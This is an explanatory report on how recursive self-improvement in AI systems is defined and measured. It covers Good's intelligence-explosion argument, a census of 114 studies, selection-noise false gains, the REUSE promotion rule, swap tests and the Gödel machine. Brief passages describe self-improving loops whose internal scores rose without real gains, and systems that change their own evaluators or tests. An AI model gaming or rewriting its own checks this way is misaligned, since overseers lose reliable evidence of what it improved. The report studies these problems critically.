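# Measuring recursive self-improvement: metrics for its different forms, and the choice between scaling and white-box analysis

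## What recursive self-improvement is, and what there is to measure

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which the improvements an AI system makes increase its own or its successors' capacity to make further improvements. Ordinary learning is not recursive in this way. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program played better with experience, but its method of learning never changed. For that reason, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of the field, classes such programs as learning systems rather than self-improving ones. A program that improved its own method of learning, then used the new method to find the next improvement, would be recursively self-improving. Whether any existing system does this to a significant degree is mostly a question of measurement.

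### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good and is usually dated to 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

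The argument contains no quantities, and it needs a machine that starts out much more capable than its makers. J. Storrs Hall, in *Self-Improving AI: An Analysis* (2007), pointed out that a weaker premise does not guarantee improvement. If people can build a machine as capable as themselves, that machine can presumably build its own equal too, but it does not follow that either can build anything more capable.

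*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) brought the idea closer to an engineering proposal. It describes a "seed AI", which is designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, so that whatever intelligence it has, however little, can help with the rest of its construction. The chapter's distinction between an improver and a content base is useful for measurement. The improver is the part of a system, or of a research process, that proposes changes, and the content base is what it changes. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while growth in the content base makes further growth easier. Human culture is one of Yudkowsky's examples. Knowledge makes more knowledge easier to acquire, so culture grew exponentially while human brains stayed essentially the same. In a strongly self-improving process,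 gains in the content base also make the improver more intelligent.

An accelerating curve doesn't prove strong self-improvement, because weak self-improvement can also produce one. Yudkowsky also cautioned against ruling out strong self-improvement when early growth doesn't accelerate. The process begins with a very weak improver, so he saw no reason to assume even exponential growth in its early stages.

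Yudkowsky went on to sketch stages in the division of labour between programmers and AI, two of which still seem relevant today. In one, the AI's work on its own parts is a sign of progress but does not noticeably speed anything up. In a later one, the AI may have taken over a significant portion of the work, but the programmers' creativity still accounts for almost all of the overall advance. A statistic about the share of AI research that AI does is compatible with either stage. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast Good's question as one about growth rates, namely what return a system gets from reinvesting its cognitive gains in itself.

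### One term, several definitions

AI companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, reports that some leading companies apply the term to any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others reserve it for AI that does this work fully autonomously. RSI in the broad sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Fully autonomous RSI has not happened yet. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models builds the next, but added that the process was not fully automated. OpenAI has announced a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and says it does not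 know how to reach "full RSI" safely. Anthropic says its model Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development, under supervision, but does not say how close that is to a fully autonomous cycle.

Researchers also use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) in different ways. Ren and colleagues' survey starts from a strict definition, on which a system must autonomously inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify its own optimisation mechanisms and operating logic. A workshop on RSI at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, had a much broader scope. Its abstract mentions agents that rewrite their prompts, pipelines that schedule continual fine-tuning, and robot software that patches its own controllers. On the workshop's site, the organisers call RSI "a concrete systems problem" and list evaluations that make self-improvement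 measurable among the things still missing. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Mingchen Zhuge both co-wrote the survey and helped organise the workshop, so the two uses do not reflect a split between rival camps. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) had already offered definitions and a survey of types, but later usage did not follow them.

Much of the dispute is about autonomy. If we define recursive self-improvement by the capacity to make further improvements, we can measure autonomy separately. We can then ask, for any case, what changes and how much of the cycle runs without people.

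### What changes

The smallest thing a system can improve is one answer. A model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, but the gain is lost when the task ends. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this extra computation, which typically leaves the model unchanged, from learning during use, which changes the model's state. Even the temporary gain usually needs outside help. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an experiment in which models from three providers went through ten rounds of self-critique with no external check. The amount of change in information fell by 55% over the rounds, but rose again when a single verification step was added in round three.

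A system can retain changes in its model or in the scaffold around it. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a foundation model with parameters $\theta$ plus a scaffold $\Sigma$, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Self-improvement is then an update that the system itself brings about, from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ or from $\Sigma_t$ to $\Sigma_{t+1}$. Changes to the weights are slow and tend to be stable, while changes to the scaffold are quick and easy to undo. In the STaR method, which changes the weights, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the reasoning that reached correct answers, and repeats the cycle. Skill libraries, which are stored instructions and code that an agent loads when it needs them, are part of the scaffold, and adding to them is a lasting change that need not be an improvement. On one benchmark that Chen and colleagues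 cite, skills written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 points, but skills written by language models gave no measurable gain.

A system can also change its improver. An early example is EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which stored its problem-solving heuristics as objects that it could modify and test. Ren and colleagues recount Schmidhuber's 1987 objection that EURISKO's success relied on a human user who interpreted the output and pruned the bad heuristics by hand. That user was therefore a good part of the improver. By contrast, designers of present-day agents often hard-code the improvement procedure and let only the thing it improves change. Chen and colleagues' scheme unfortunately has no separate category for the improver, on which Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong processes depends.

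The evaluator is whatever decides which version is better, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a second model acting as judge. If it changes along with the system, a rising score may only mean that the standard has changed. Chen and colleagues distinguish forms of self-improvement mainly by whether the evaluator stays fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, while open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor.

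The largest thing to measure is a whole laboratory's research process, in which models write code, run experiments and find algorithms that go into their successors. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent at Google, found faster matrix-multiplication kernels and better data-centre scheduling, and Google used such results in its AI infrastructure. The research process combines people, models and computers. No one can copy this combination and run it twice, so it is much harder to experiment on than an agent in a sandbox.

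### Who checks the change

Loop closure is the degree to which a cycle of improvement runs without human decisions. Chen and colleagues use three grades. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal selects the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. The grade does not depend on how ambitious the improvement is. A chatbot that silently corrects its own draft runs a closed loop on a trivial task, while a laboratory can hand most of its coding to models and still have people approve every step. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the middle grade.

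The more closed a loop is, the more its results depend on the score that steers it. The development signal is the score or judgment that guides which changes a loop proposes and keeps. An audit is an evaluation that played no part in choosing the changes it assesses. A-Evolve-Training, the system in the survey that comes closest to a closed research loop, shows why this distinction matters. It ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human involvement, though people had set the objective and search space. It came 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, candidates were reaching record highs on its internal metric while the external score stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. Strictly speaking, the external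 score was then no longer an audit, because the loop had used it to change how it judged candidates.

Chen and colleagues judge measurement suitable for governance to be the field's least studied area. Such measurement would provide auditable evidence of what a training loop is and is not improving, up to a demonstration that a loop has not improved itself past some threshold. Proposals for a verified slowdown of AI development require this evidence, but the survey found essentially no technical literature on it. The ranking is not based on a direct count. The closest figure is 60 of 1,250 papers, which covers theory, limits and safety together, and the search terms partly shaped that proportion. The collection is also a sample, sorted largely by automatic rules, and it cannot include work that laboratories keep private. A private verification method might exist, but it would be of little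 use to a regulator who cannot inspect it.

### Better, or better at getting better

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 programming tasks, spends a week editing its own code, and then solves 50. The claim that the final system performs better than the initial one is a product claim. It holds if an audit on fresh tasks shows about the same gap, and it is the only claim that matters to most users.

If an agent edits itself and its score rises from 20 to 50, the gain does not show that the agent became better at improving itself. The same gain could have happened in two ways. The agent may have made only obvious repairs that it was able to make from the start, such as adding a missing search tool or extending a time limit that was too short, and worked through them with the same skill throughout. Or an early edit may have made it better at diagnosing its own failures, so that it then made edits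 the original agent would never have found.

A process claim is about the improvement process itself. It may be that gains accumulate, with one change building on another; that they repeat when someone runs the loop again; that they come from a better improver; or that they compound, with each improver producing a better one. Gains can accumulate and repeat even if the improver never changes. To test whether it changed, experimenters can run a swap test, in which the first-day and last-day agents each try to improve the same 20-point system on the same budget, and an audit compares the successors. They can also run a frozen-improver control, repeating the week with the improver held fixed and comparing the outcome with the original run. If the frozen run also reaches 50, the agent's changes to its own improver contributed nothing to that week's gain.

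In practice, training can improve a model without improving the training process. Chen and colleagues cite a diagnosis of industrial pipelines that retrained a model on preference data in successive campaigns. The model could keep learned behaviours, but the pipeline accumulated no knowledge of how to run the next campaign.

### Results, mechanisms and the bitter lesson

A black-box measure uses only a system's outputs or results. The simplest is a benchmark score. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model; examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Anthropic's version of it (AECI). Uplift is the factor by which access to AI multiplies a researcher's output. Feedback strength, written r, is the number of doublings of software efficiency gained per doubling of cumulative research effort. At r = 2, doubling cumulative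 effort quadruples efficiency. Black-box measures work even on systems that nobody understands, which is a large advantage at present. Their weakness, as in the example, is that different causes can produce the same number.

White-box analysis is the study of a system's code, weights or internal computations to establish what a change did and why. Its difficulty depends on what changed. When an agent edits its scaffold, a programmer can read the changed text and code line by line. When an update changes a network's weights, many numbers shift slightly, and an analyst has to work out which internal computations now differ and whether the difference matters. The analysis may show whether a change altered the improver at all, but it can't by itself measure how much the change helps.

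In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Scaling here means seeking gains by applying more computation to general search and learning methods. Applied to RSI, Sutton's thesis suggests giving a self-modifying system more computation and judging it by its results, and spending less effort on understanding how it works inside.

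That advice confuses what produces improvement with what measures it. Sutton's thesis is about what produces it. A laboratory could accept the thesis, get every gain from scaling, and still examine the model's internals to learn what a gain consisted of. A programmer could also derive a change from a close study of the code and then check it using only a score. But once a loop selects changes by a measure, whether a test result or a reading of the network's internals, that measure helps to produce the improvement, and auditing the improvement requires a different one.

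## What evidence each claim of self-improvement needs: a census of 114 studies

Earlier surveys of recursive self-improvement (RSI) set out which tests a claim needs, but they did not count how often researchers run them. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides that count by comparing what each of 114 studies claims about self-improvement with the experiments it reports. Most of the studies test the final system, and far fewer test the process that produced it.

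### The studies and the coding

On 17 October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for papers whose title or abstract contains "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) or a close variant. They found 173 records and dropped surveys, position papers, pure theory, and benchmarks with no improving system of their own. That left 114 studies that ran a loop in which an AI system's outputs or experience help to propose changes, some of which the loop keeps. They kept studies whose loops failed to improve anything. Of the 114 studies, 90 call their own system RSI and the other 24 mention RSI only as motivation. The figures below are for the 90 unless stated otherwise. The literature is very new, with 106 of the 173 records appearing on or after 1 September 2026.

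An AI assistant first proposed 30 codes for each study, such as whether the loop ran more than once, and cited a passage to support each one. A human coder then coded 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the assistant's codes. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader settled the disagreements without knowing which code came from whom, and sided with the human 174 times and with the assistant 3 times. The assistant therefore got about a fifth of the codes in this sample wrong.

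Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the settled codes for the sampled studies, and a separate blind coder redid every comparison between improvers. For the other 85 studies, they tightened the rules and had the assistant recode the affected items, but no person checked most of those codes individually. The remaining errors probably make the field's evidence look stronger than it is. Of the sampled studies that stayed eligible, 41% test the final system on tasks that weren't used to select it, compared with 64% of the studies outside the sample.

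### Five claims

The census distinguishes one product claim from four process claims, and pairs each with the experiment that would support it.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Product: the final system beats the initial one | A gain on held-out tasks, with equal evaluation budgets and a grader independent of the development judge | A higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
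| Accumulation: performance rises over the rounds | An audit of each retained version on one fixed set of tasks | Development scores for each round, or one audit at the end |
| Repeatability: the loop produces gains when someone runs it again | Two or more independent runs of the whole loop, each with an audit | Repeated tests of one evolved system |
| Improver gain: a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test | A better final system, or an improver that is able to edit itself |
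| Compounding: the improver gains themselves grow | A series of swap tests with growing differences, and the total cost | Accelerating development scores, or a few good rounds |

These claims are not successive stages of self-improvement. Many useful systems accumulate and repeat gains with a fixed improver, and an improver can get better during a run in which the system's own scores never rise. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and a paper that claims only a better product needs no evidence about the process.

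Studies usually support a product claim with what *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) calls offline evaluation. The system improves itself on training tasks, then the experimenters switch off all further updates and test it on tasks it has not seen. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), scores on held-out tasks rose in all six settings, by 2.75 to 6.41 points. In five of the six, they rose more than scores on the tasks used to guide the self-improvement, so those scores did not overstate the improvement.

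*RSI-Env* (2026), an environment in which agents can retrain their models and edit their scaffolds, contains a small example of accumulation. An agent scored 82.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and reached 85.0% after editing its scaffold. The edited system then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, raising the score to 88.0%. The edited system did make the second improvement, but each step added three points, so an improver of constant skill could have made both. A single sequence also doesn't show how often a new run would produce similar gains.

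### How a loop with no gains reports some

Suppose a loop makes 99 proposals, none better or worse than the system it started with. Each gets a score on a development set that includes some random noise, and the loop accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current version.

The current version always holds the highest score so far. Proposal number $i$ therefore replaces it only if it has the highest of the $i+1$ scores seen up to that point, counting the initial system's. All the systems are equally good, so each of those scores is equally likely to be the highest, and the chance of acceptance is $1/(i+1)$. The expected number of accepted changes is

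$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{100}\approx 4.2.$$

The reported gain is the highest of the 100 scores minus the first. With normally distributed noise, the highest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the reported gain averages about 5 points. An unbiased audit of the final system would find no gain on average.

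Noise of this size isn't unusual. If a system has an even chance of solving each of 625 tasks, its score varies by 2 points from one attempt to the next. The false gain would also look convincing. The chance of acceptance falls from one in two for the first proposal to one in a hundred for the last, so the score climbs quickly and then levels off, much as it would if a real search had used up the easy improvements.

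The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in real loops they usually are not. Candidates tested on the same tasks share part of their errors, and if they shared all of them, the loop would accept nothing. The result is therefore a reference point, and the false gain in a particular loop may be much smaller. Still, selection does inflate scores in practice. The developers of Athanor, a system that automates post-training research, re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

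Experimenters can measure the false gain in their own loop with a null control, which runs the same loop on the same budget but with shuffled feedback or proposals that cannot help. Any gain the null loop shows comes from selection alone. If the real loop shows a gain of 12 points and the null loop 5, a large part of the 12 should not be counted as improvement. Of the 90 studies, 17 report such a control.

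### The REUSE promotion rule

A null control reveals false gains after the fact, but a stricter rule for accepting changes can prevent most of them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a rule, REUSE, for loops that use the same evaluation set in every round.

Chance affects the results of such a loop because the loop picks the best of several candidates and repeats this over many rounds. Standard corrections for multiple tests deal with both, but they assume that earlier results did not influence the design of the candidates. A self-improving agent violates this assumption because it sees which changes scored well, proposes similar ones, and tests them on the same tasks.

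REUSE restricts what the agent can see. In each round the agent learns only which of its $K$ candidates the rule promoted, if any. It never learns a score. The evaluation set can then influence later candidates only through the record of promotions, and there are only so many records a run could produce. For any one possible record, the candidates are settled without reference to the evaluation set, so an ordinary statistical test is valid. REUSE spreads one overall error allowance, $\alpha$, over every comparison that could arise under any record. In round $t$, after $p$ promotions, each comparison gets

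$$\delta_{t,p}=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}\cdot\frac{1}{K^{p+1}\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways $p$ promotions could fall among the earlier rounds. Each promotion could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, and the current round adds $K$ more, which gives the power of $K$. The fractions with $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ keep the total within $\alpha$. For each comparison, REUSE takes the tasks on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds and computes how probable the candidate's share of wins would be if a fair coin decided each task. It promotes a candidate only if that probability falls below a set fraction of the allowance, and uses the rest of the allowance to maintain a lower bound on the total improvement. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run is then a real improvement on the kind of task that the evaluation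 set samples.

The allowance shrinks at an alarming rate. With $\alpha$ at 5% and eight candidates a round, each comparison in round 1 gets about 0.16%. In round 100, after three promotions, it gets about 4 parts in 10 million billion. The practical cost is much lower, because the smallest gain that the rule can reliably detect is roughly

$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

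where $n$ is the number of evaluation tasks and $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two systems differ. The allowance enters only through a logarithm under a square root. With 10,000 tasks and systems that differ on a tenth of them, the detectable gain rises from about 1.2 points in round 1 to about 2.7 points in round 100.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a loop in which a language model adjusts a program that classifies forest-cover data. They ran each method 30 times, for 200 rounds per run. With 2,000 evaluation examples, a loop that always promoted the top-scoring candidate made about 390 promotions across the 30 runs, 75 of which brought no improvement on 50,000 examples that no method had seen. REUSE made about 96 promotions, all of which brought improvement on those unseen examples.

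The final classifier's accuracy rose by 7.04 points with the naive rule and by 7.02 with REUSE, a difference well within the noise. The naive loop's false promotions did little lasting harm to its classifier, and its evaluation set overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points, far less than the null-loop calculation might suggest. Unlike the naive rule, REUSE provided a reliable record of which steps had helped, which a process claim needs. The same language model proposed the changes throughout, so the experiment did not test whether REUSE works when the improver also changes.

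### Audits that share the judge's bias

Fresh tasks protect an audit against lucky scores but not against a biased grader. Suppose the development judge is a language model that gives longer answers higher scores. The loop will learn to write long answers, and an audit on new tasks will also reward length if the same model grades it.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng write $b$ for the judge's bias towards a system and $\lambda$ for the degree to which the audit grader shares it. If nothing else biases the audit, it overstates the expected gain by

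$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(S_{\text{final}})-b(S_{0})\big].$$

An unrelated grader has a $\lambda$ of 0, and the same judge used in the same way has a $\lambda$ of 1. If the loop raises the bias by 6 points and the audit grader shares half of it, the audit overstates the gain by 3 points, and adding more test tasks will not reduce that error.

A judge from another developer is not necessarily independent. In one self-play experiment, judges from several model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. To estimate $\lambda$, researchers need a reference whose errors are independent of the judge's, such as a program that checks the answer or a panel of experts with known agreement. Such references are easy to find in coding and mathematics. Of the 90 studies, 65 work in areas with checkable answers, and most of their audits rely on running code or on reference answers.

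The other 25 include open-ended work, where the problem is harder. Human raters alone grade the audit in one, a model judge alone in four, and a mixture of graders in 15. The remaining five have no audit beyond the development tasks. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system also changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of these 14 report no fixed external reference to govern the changes.

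### A better improver or an easier start

Even a perfect audit of every version does not settle the claim that the improver got better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two states of a system, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises the score by 0.1 from state A and by 0.8 from state B. If a run uses its early improver in state A and its later improver in state B, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good and state B is just easier to improve.

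The opposite mistake is also possible. As a system nears the top of its benchmark, it has less left to gain, so its gains may shrink even while the improver gets better. More runs of the same loop would not settle whether the improver is getting better. If a given system state always comes with the same improver, no run shows what a different improver would have done from that state. Random variation between runs can weaken this pairing a little, but it stays nearly fixed in a loop that edits its improver only through changes the loop itself makes and keeps.

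The swap test breaks the link on purpose. A survey by Hao Wu and colleagues had already proposed it under the name "paired probe". *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds several practical details, and together they give this procedure:

1. Save the earlier and the later improver, and freeze both. If an improver is allowed to revise itself during the test, fix the rules for that in advance and treat them as part of the improver.
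2. Make identical copies of one starting system.
3. Let each improver work on its own copy with the same budget, and state what the budget counts: tokens, training computation or hours. An equal number of proposals can hide very unequal costs.
4. Audit the successors on tasks that neither improver has used.
5. Repeat the comparison in independent runs, perhaps from several starting systems, and report the average difference with its uncertainty.

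Step 4 audits the successors because, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes, researchers can assess a change to an improvement procedure only indirectly, through the systems it produces. The later improver should also achieve a positive gain of its own, because otherwise it could beat the earlier one merely by doing less damage.

The starting copies must be identical in everything except the improver. Equal scores are not enough, as states A and B show. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reclassified two comparisons because the copies differed in other ways. In one, a system called SwarmRSI started new tasks with notes from its earlier research, and the notes contained parts of solutions. The other, an experiment with a system called Hyperagents, transferred the agent that does the tasks along with the agent that improves it.

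Swap tests have produced mixed results. MetaRSI gave one copy of a system to the original improver and an identical copy to an updated version. On equal budgets, the original added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2. STOP, a program that improves code and can rewrite its own source, produced a better improver when it ran on GPT-4, but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. An improver's gain may therefore depend on the underlying model, so a positive result on one model is weak evidence about another.

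A third case shows how much product and process evidence can differ. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system called AIDE² evolved a new scaffold using one inexpensive model, Gemini 3 Flash. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, that model scored 1,858 with the new scaffold, while the much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original scaffold on the same budget. The gains carried over to all three models in the experiment, though they were smaller on a second benchmark. The researchers also compared an agent that AIDE² had discovered with the human-engineered one as improvers. From the same start, the two finished at 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers called the comparison inconclusive, and with only three runs for each agent, they could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

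A frozen-improver control, such as those for the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, compares a version whose improver changes with one whose improver stays fixed. If the changing version wins, it was worth letting the improver change over that run. This doesn't show that the later improver is better than the earlier one from a common start, because the two runs usually pass through different states. For example, one early edit might take the changing version to the easy state B while the fixed version stays in state A, even though both improvers would do equally well from either state. The benefit would still be real, and an engineer choosing a design should care about it.

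The later improver might win a swap test because people had upgraded it by hand. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, set two further conditions for calling a process recursive. What the improver retains from earlier repairs must make its next revision better, and the improved improver must then help produce its own next improvement. They propose a two-round experiment to test these conditions. In the robotics studies they reviewed, robots get better at tasks and some learning procedures improve too, but no study has isolated a gain that comes from recursion.

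### How often the evidence appears

Of the 90 studies, 81 (90%) evaluate the final system on something beyond the development tasks. This criterion is generous because it counts studies that also used the test tasks to choose which version to report, held out only part of the headline result, or did not state how the test tasks related to the loop. Only 54 (60%) use tasks that played no part in any selection. Among studies of the same kind in the human-coded sample, the share was 45%, which is probably more accurate.

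Forty-five studies claim accumulation and 27 of them audit several rounds, but only seven give development and audit scores for the same rounds, which readers need to see whether the two move together. Repeatability has much less support. Only 20 studies (22%) audit two or more runs of the whole loop, and 66 either ran it once or do not give the number of runs. An obvious reason is that runs are expensive, since one can involve training several models.

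Twenty-six studies claim a better improver, and 23 of them report a comparison that bears on the claim. Only four ran a swap test on matched budgets. Another three compared improvers from the same start without stating that the budgets were equal, seven used a frozen-improver control, and nine made some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator or running a different method. In 22 of the 23 studies, the comparison favoured the study's own process. That share is surprisingly high for such difficult experiments. Unfavourable comparisons may have gone unpublished, and a census of papers cannot show how many.

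Only 33 studies (37%) compare their loop with a baseline given an equal budget, such as drawing many answers from the initial system and keeping the best. In the others, extra computation alone might account for some or all of the gain.

Of the 90 studies, 26 report development and audit results in comparable form, and in 22 of those the audit did not fully confirm the development gains. That proportion is not a failure rate, because authors may be more likely to publish both figures when there is a discrepancy to explain, and some of the discrepancies concern a baseline or a version that the authors had discarded.

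Human coding independently supports only one pattern, that fewer studies audit reruns than test the product. Within the sample, ten studies tested on fully unused tasks without auditing reruns, and only two audited reruns without testing on fully unused tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also coded the 20 works that Wu and colleagues had picked as representative, 18 of which lie outside the arXiv search. Five of the 20 audit reruns. Of the eight that claim a better improver, only STOP had a matched swap test. Studies posted since September 2026 do somewhat better than earlier ones on several measures, but the numbers are too small to tell a trend from chance.

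### A reporting standard, and the limits of the counts

Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose a reporting standard in which a study has to meet only the requirements for the claims it makes. Every study would state its claim and scope, what the loop retains between rounds, which signal guided the changes, how the authors chose the version they report, and what resources the work used. Studies should also report human repairs. In one robotics project, people made about two repairs to the scaffold for every skill the loop accepted, and a reader would want to know that before crediting the loop with the improvement.

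Each claim also needs the evidence listed for it in the table above, and some study designs add further conditions. Authors who use a model as the audit judge should check it against a reference on outputs produced after the optimisation, because the system may by then have learned the judge's weaknesses. Authors who score many candidates should add a null control or a promotion rule that allows for noise. Authors with only one run should limit the claim to that run. The standard also separates three quantities that papers tend to blur: the resources the final system needs to do a task, the resources the loop used in the search, and the total, including failed candidates and human labour. The total matters because a loop can outperform the alternative on an equal search budget and still not be worth running.

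The standard would help readers of published work most. It would do less for what Chen and colleagues call governance-grade measurement in their survey of 1,250 papers, because a laboratory that publishes nothing about its self-improvement loop would report nothing under it.

The counts have limits too. The search found papers by their label, so it missed similar systems whose papers don't use the phrase, and the 20 selected representative works only partly fill that gap. The codes record what authors wrote, and authors may have run controls they didn't report. Most importantly, the census treats a missing control as absent and never as failed, so the 22 studies that claim a better improver without a matched swap test may well be right.

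## Proving a change before making it: the Gödel machine

The experiments in the census all test a change after it is made, so lucky scores or a biased grader can distort their results. A proof made in advance would avoid both problems. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call this the strictest mathematical form of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. The design is the limiting case of white-box analysis, because all the evidence for a change comes from reasoning about the code and its surroundings.

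### The parts of the machine

The initial program has two parts that share the computer's time. The solver deals with the environment, and it can be any existing learning method. The proof searcher looks for rewrites worth making. It reasons from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the initial contents of that memory, including the machine's own code;
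- the environment, which may be as vague as "some unknown computable probability distribution produces the inputs";
- the rewards and costs, and the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life;
- ordinary arithmetic and probability.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, much as some short programs print their own source code.

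The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which write proofs line by line. A technique can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what the machine's memory currently holds, so no invalid step can get in. The goal is a target theorem about some time $t_1$:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big].$$

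Here $u$ is the utility function, $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $\oplus$ means "with the switchbit set to this value". If the switchbit is 1, the machine runs the candidate rewrite at $t_1$. If it is 0, the machine continues as before, including its search for other rewrites.

### One rewrite, worked through

Schmidhuber mentions an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. Suppose the machine will run for 1,000,000 steps, and each press takes one step and earns one unit of reward. The solver is a sophisticated general method that spends its first 900,000 steps preparing and earns nothing during that time. The candidate rewrite replaces the whole program, including the proof searcher, with a loop that presses the lever. Installing it takes 1,000 steps.

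To justify a switch at step 60,000, a proof technique has to establish three things:

1. The new loop starts at step 61,000 and presses the lever at every step from then on. By the environment axioms, it earns 939,000 units.
2. Without the switch, the old solver earns nothing before step 900,000, unless another rewrite replaces it first.
3. No other rewrite can take over before step 62,000, because the searcher needs at least 2,000 steps to find and check another proof. The lever pays at most one unit a step, so waiting can't earn more than 938,000.

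Since 939,000 is more than 938,000, the target theorem follows. The technique needed only an upper limit on what waiting would earn. If the proof is ready before step 60,000, the machine sets the switchbit, waits for that step and hands control to the new code. Otherwise, the searcher needs another proof for a later step.

Until the searcher finds a proof, it keeps trying techniques while the solver continues its preparation. If none succeeds, the machine finishes its lifetime with at most 100,000 units. Seeing the reward arrive after a few lever presses would not justify the rewrite, because each observation enters the proof as a fact about one moment, and only the environment axioms allow a conclusion about the next press.

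### What the optimality theorem guarantees

The third point above is the idea behind Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. The option of not switching includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, so a proof that switching is better also shows that it beats waiting for any of them. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense. Schmidhuber was asked what stops a later self-change from being destructive. He replied on the science website Serious Science that the theorem already addresses this, because the proof of the first change has to account for all the later changes it affects.

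The theorem's "globally optimal" has a limited meaning. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine ever finds a rewrite, or that the one it finds is the best program in existence. A version of the lever loop that installed in ten steps would have been better, but the machine should still take the slower one if finding the faster one would take more time than it saved.

A proved target theorem establishes, relative to one set of axioms, that a specific change raises expected utility. It need not show by how much, so a series of these theorems doesn't give a rate of improvement. Counting them doesn't measure improvement either, because one large rewrite can achieve as much as fifty small ones. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with $\geq$ in place of $>$, under which the machine may accept changes that bring no gain.

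A certificate also isn't evidence of recursion. The lever loop provably earns more, but the machine has deleted its proof searcher, so it can never improve itself again. Schmidhuber accepts this and calls such environments uninteresting. In the census's terms, the certificate supports a product claim, and needs no audit if the axioms are true. To show that the improver got better, the machine would have to prove a different theorem, about the outcome of a swap test.

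### The cost of searching, and changes with no proof

Schmidhuber's initial searcher works in phases. Each phase doubles the total time and divides it among proof techniques in proportion to their prior probability. If a technique $w$ has probability $P(w)$ and would need $f$ steps to write its proof, the search takes at most on the order of $f/P(w)$ steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because the constant $1/P(w)$ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, but that constant can be enormous. With 32 possible instructions and a technique 20 instructions long, $1/P(w)$ is $32^{20}$, or about $10^{30}$. A computer that runs $10^{18}$ steps a second could then need about 40,000 years for every step the technique takes.

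The machine may speed up its own proof searcher, but it has to use the original, slow searcher to find the proof that justifies the first speedup. Designers could start it with a better theorem prover, or add useful theorems to the axioms so that it doesn't have to derive them. Schmidhuber left open which theorems those should be.
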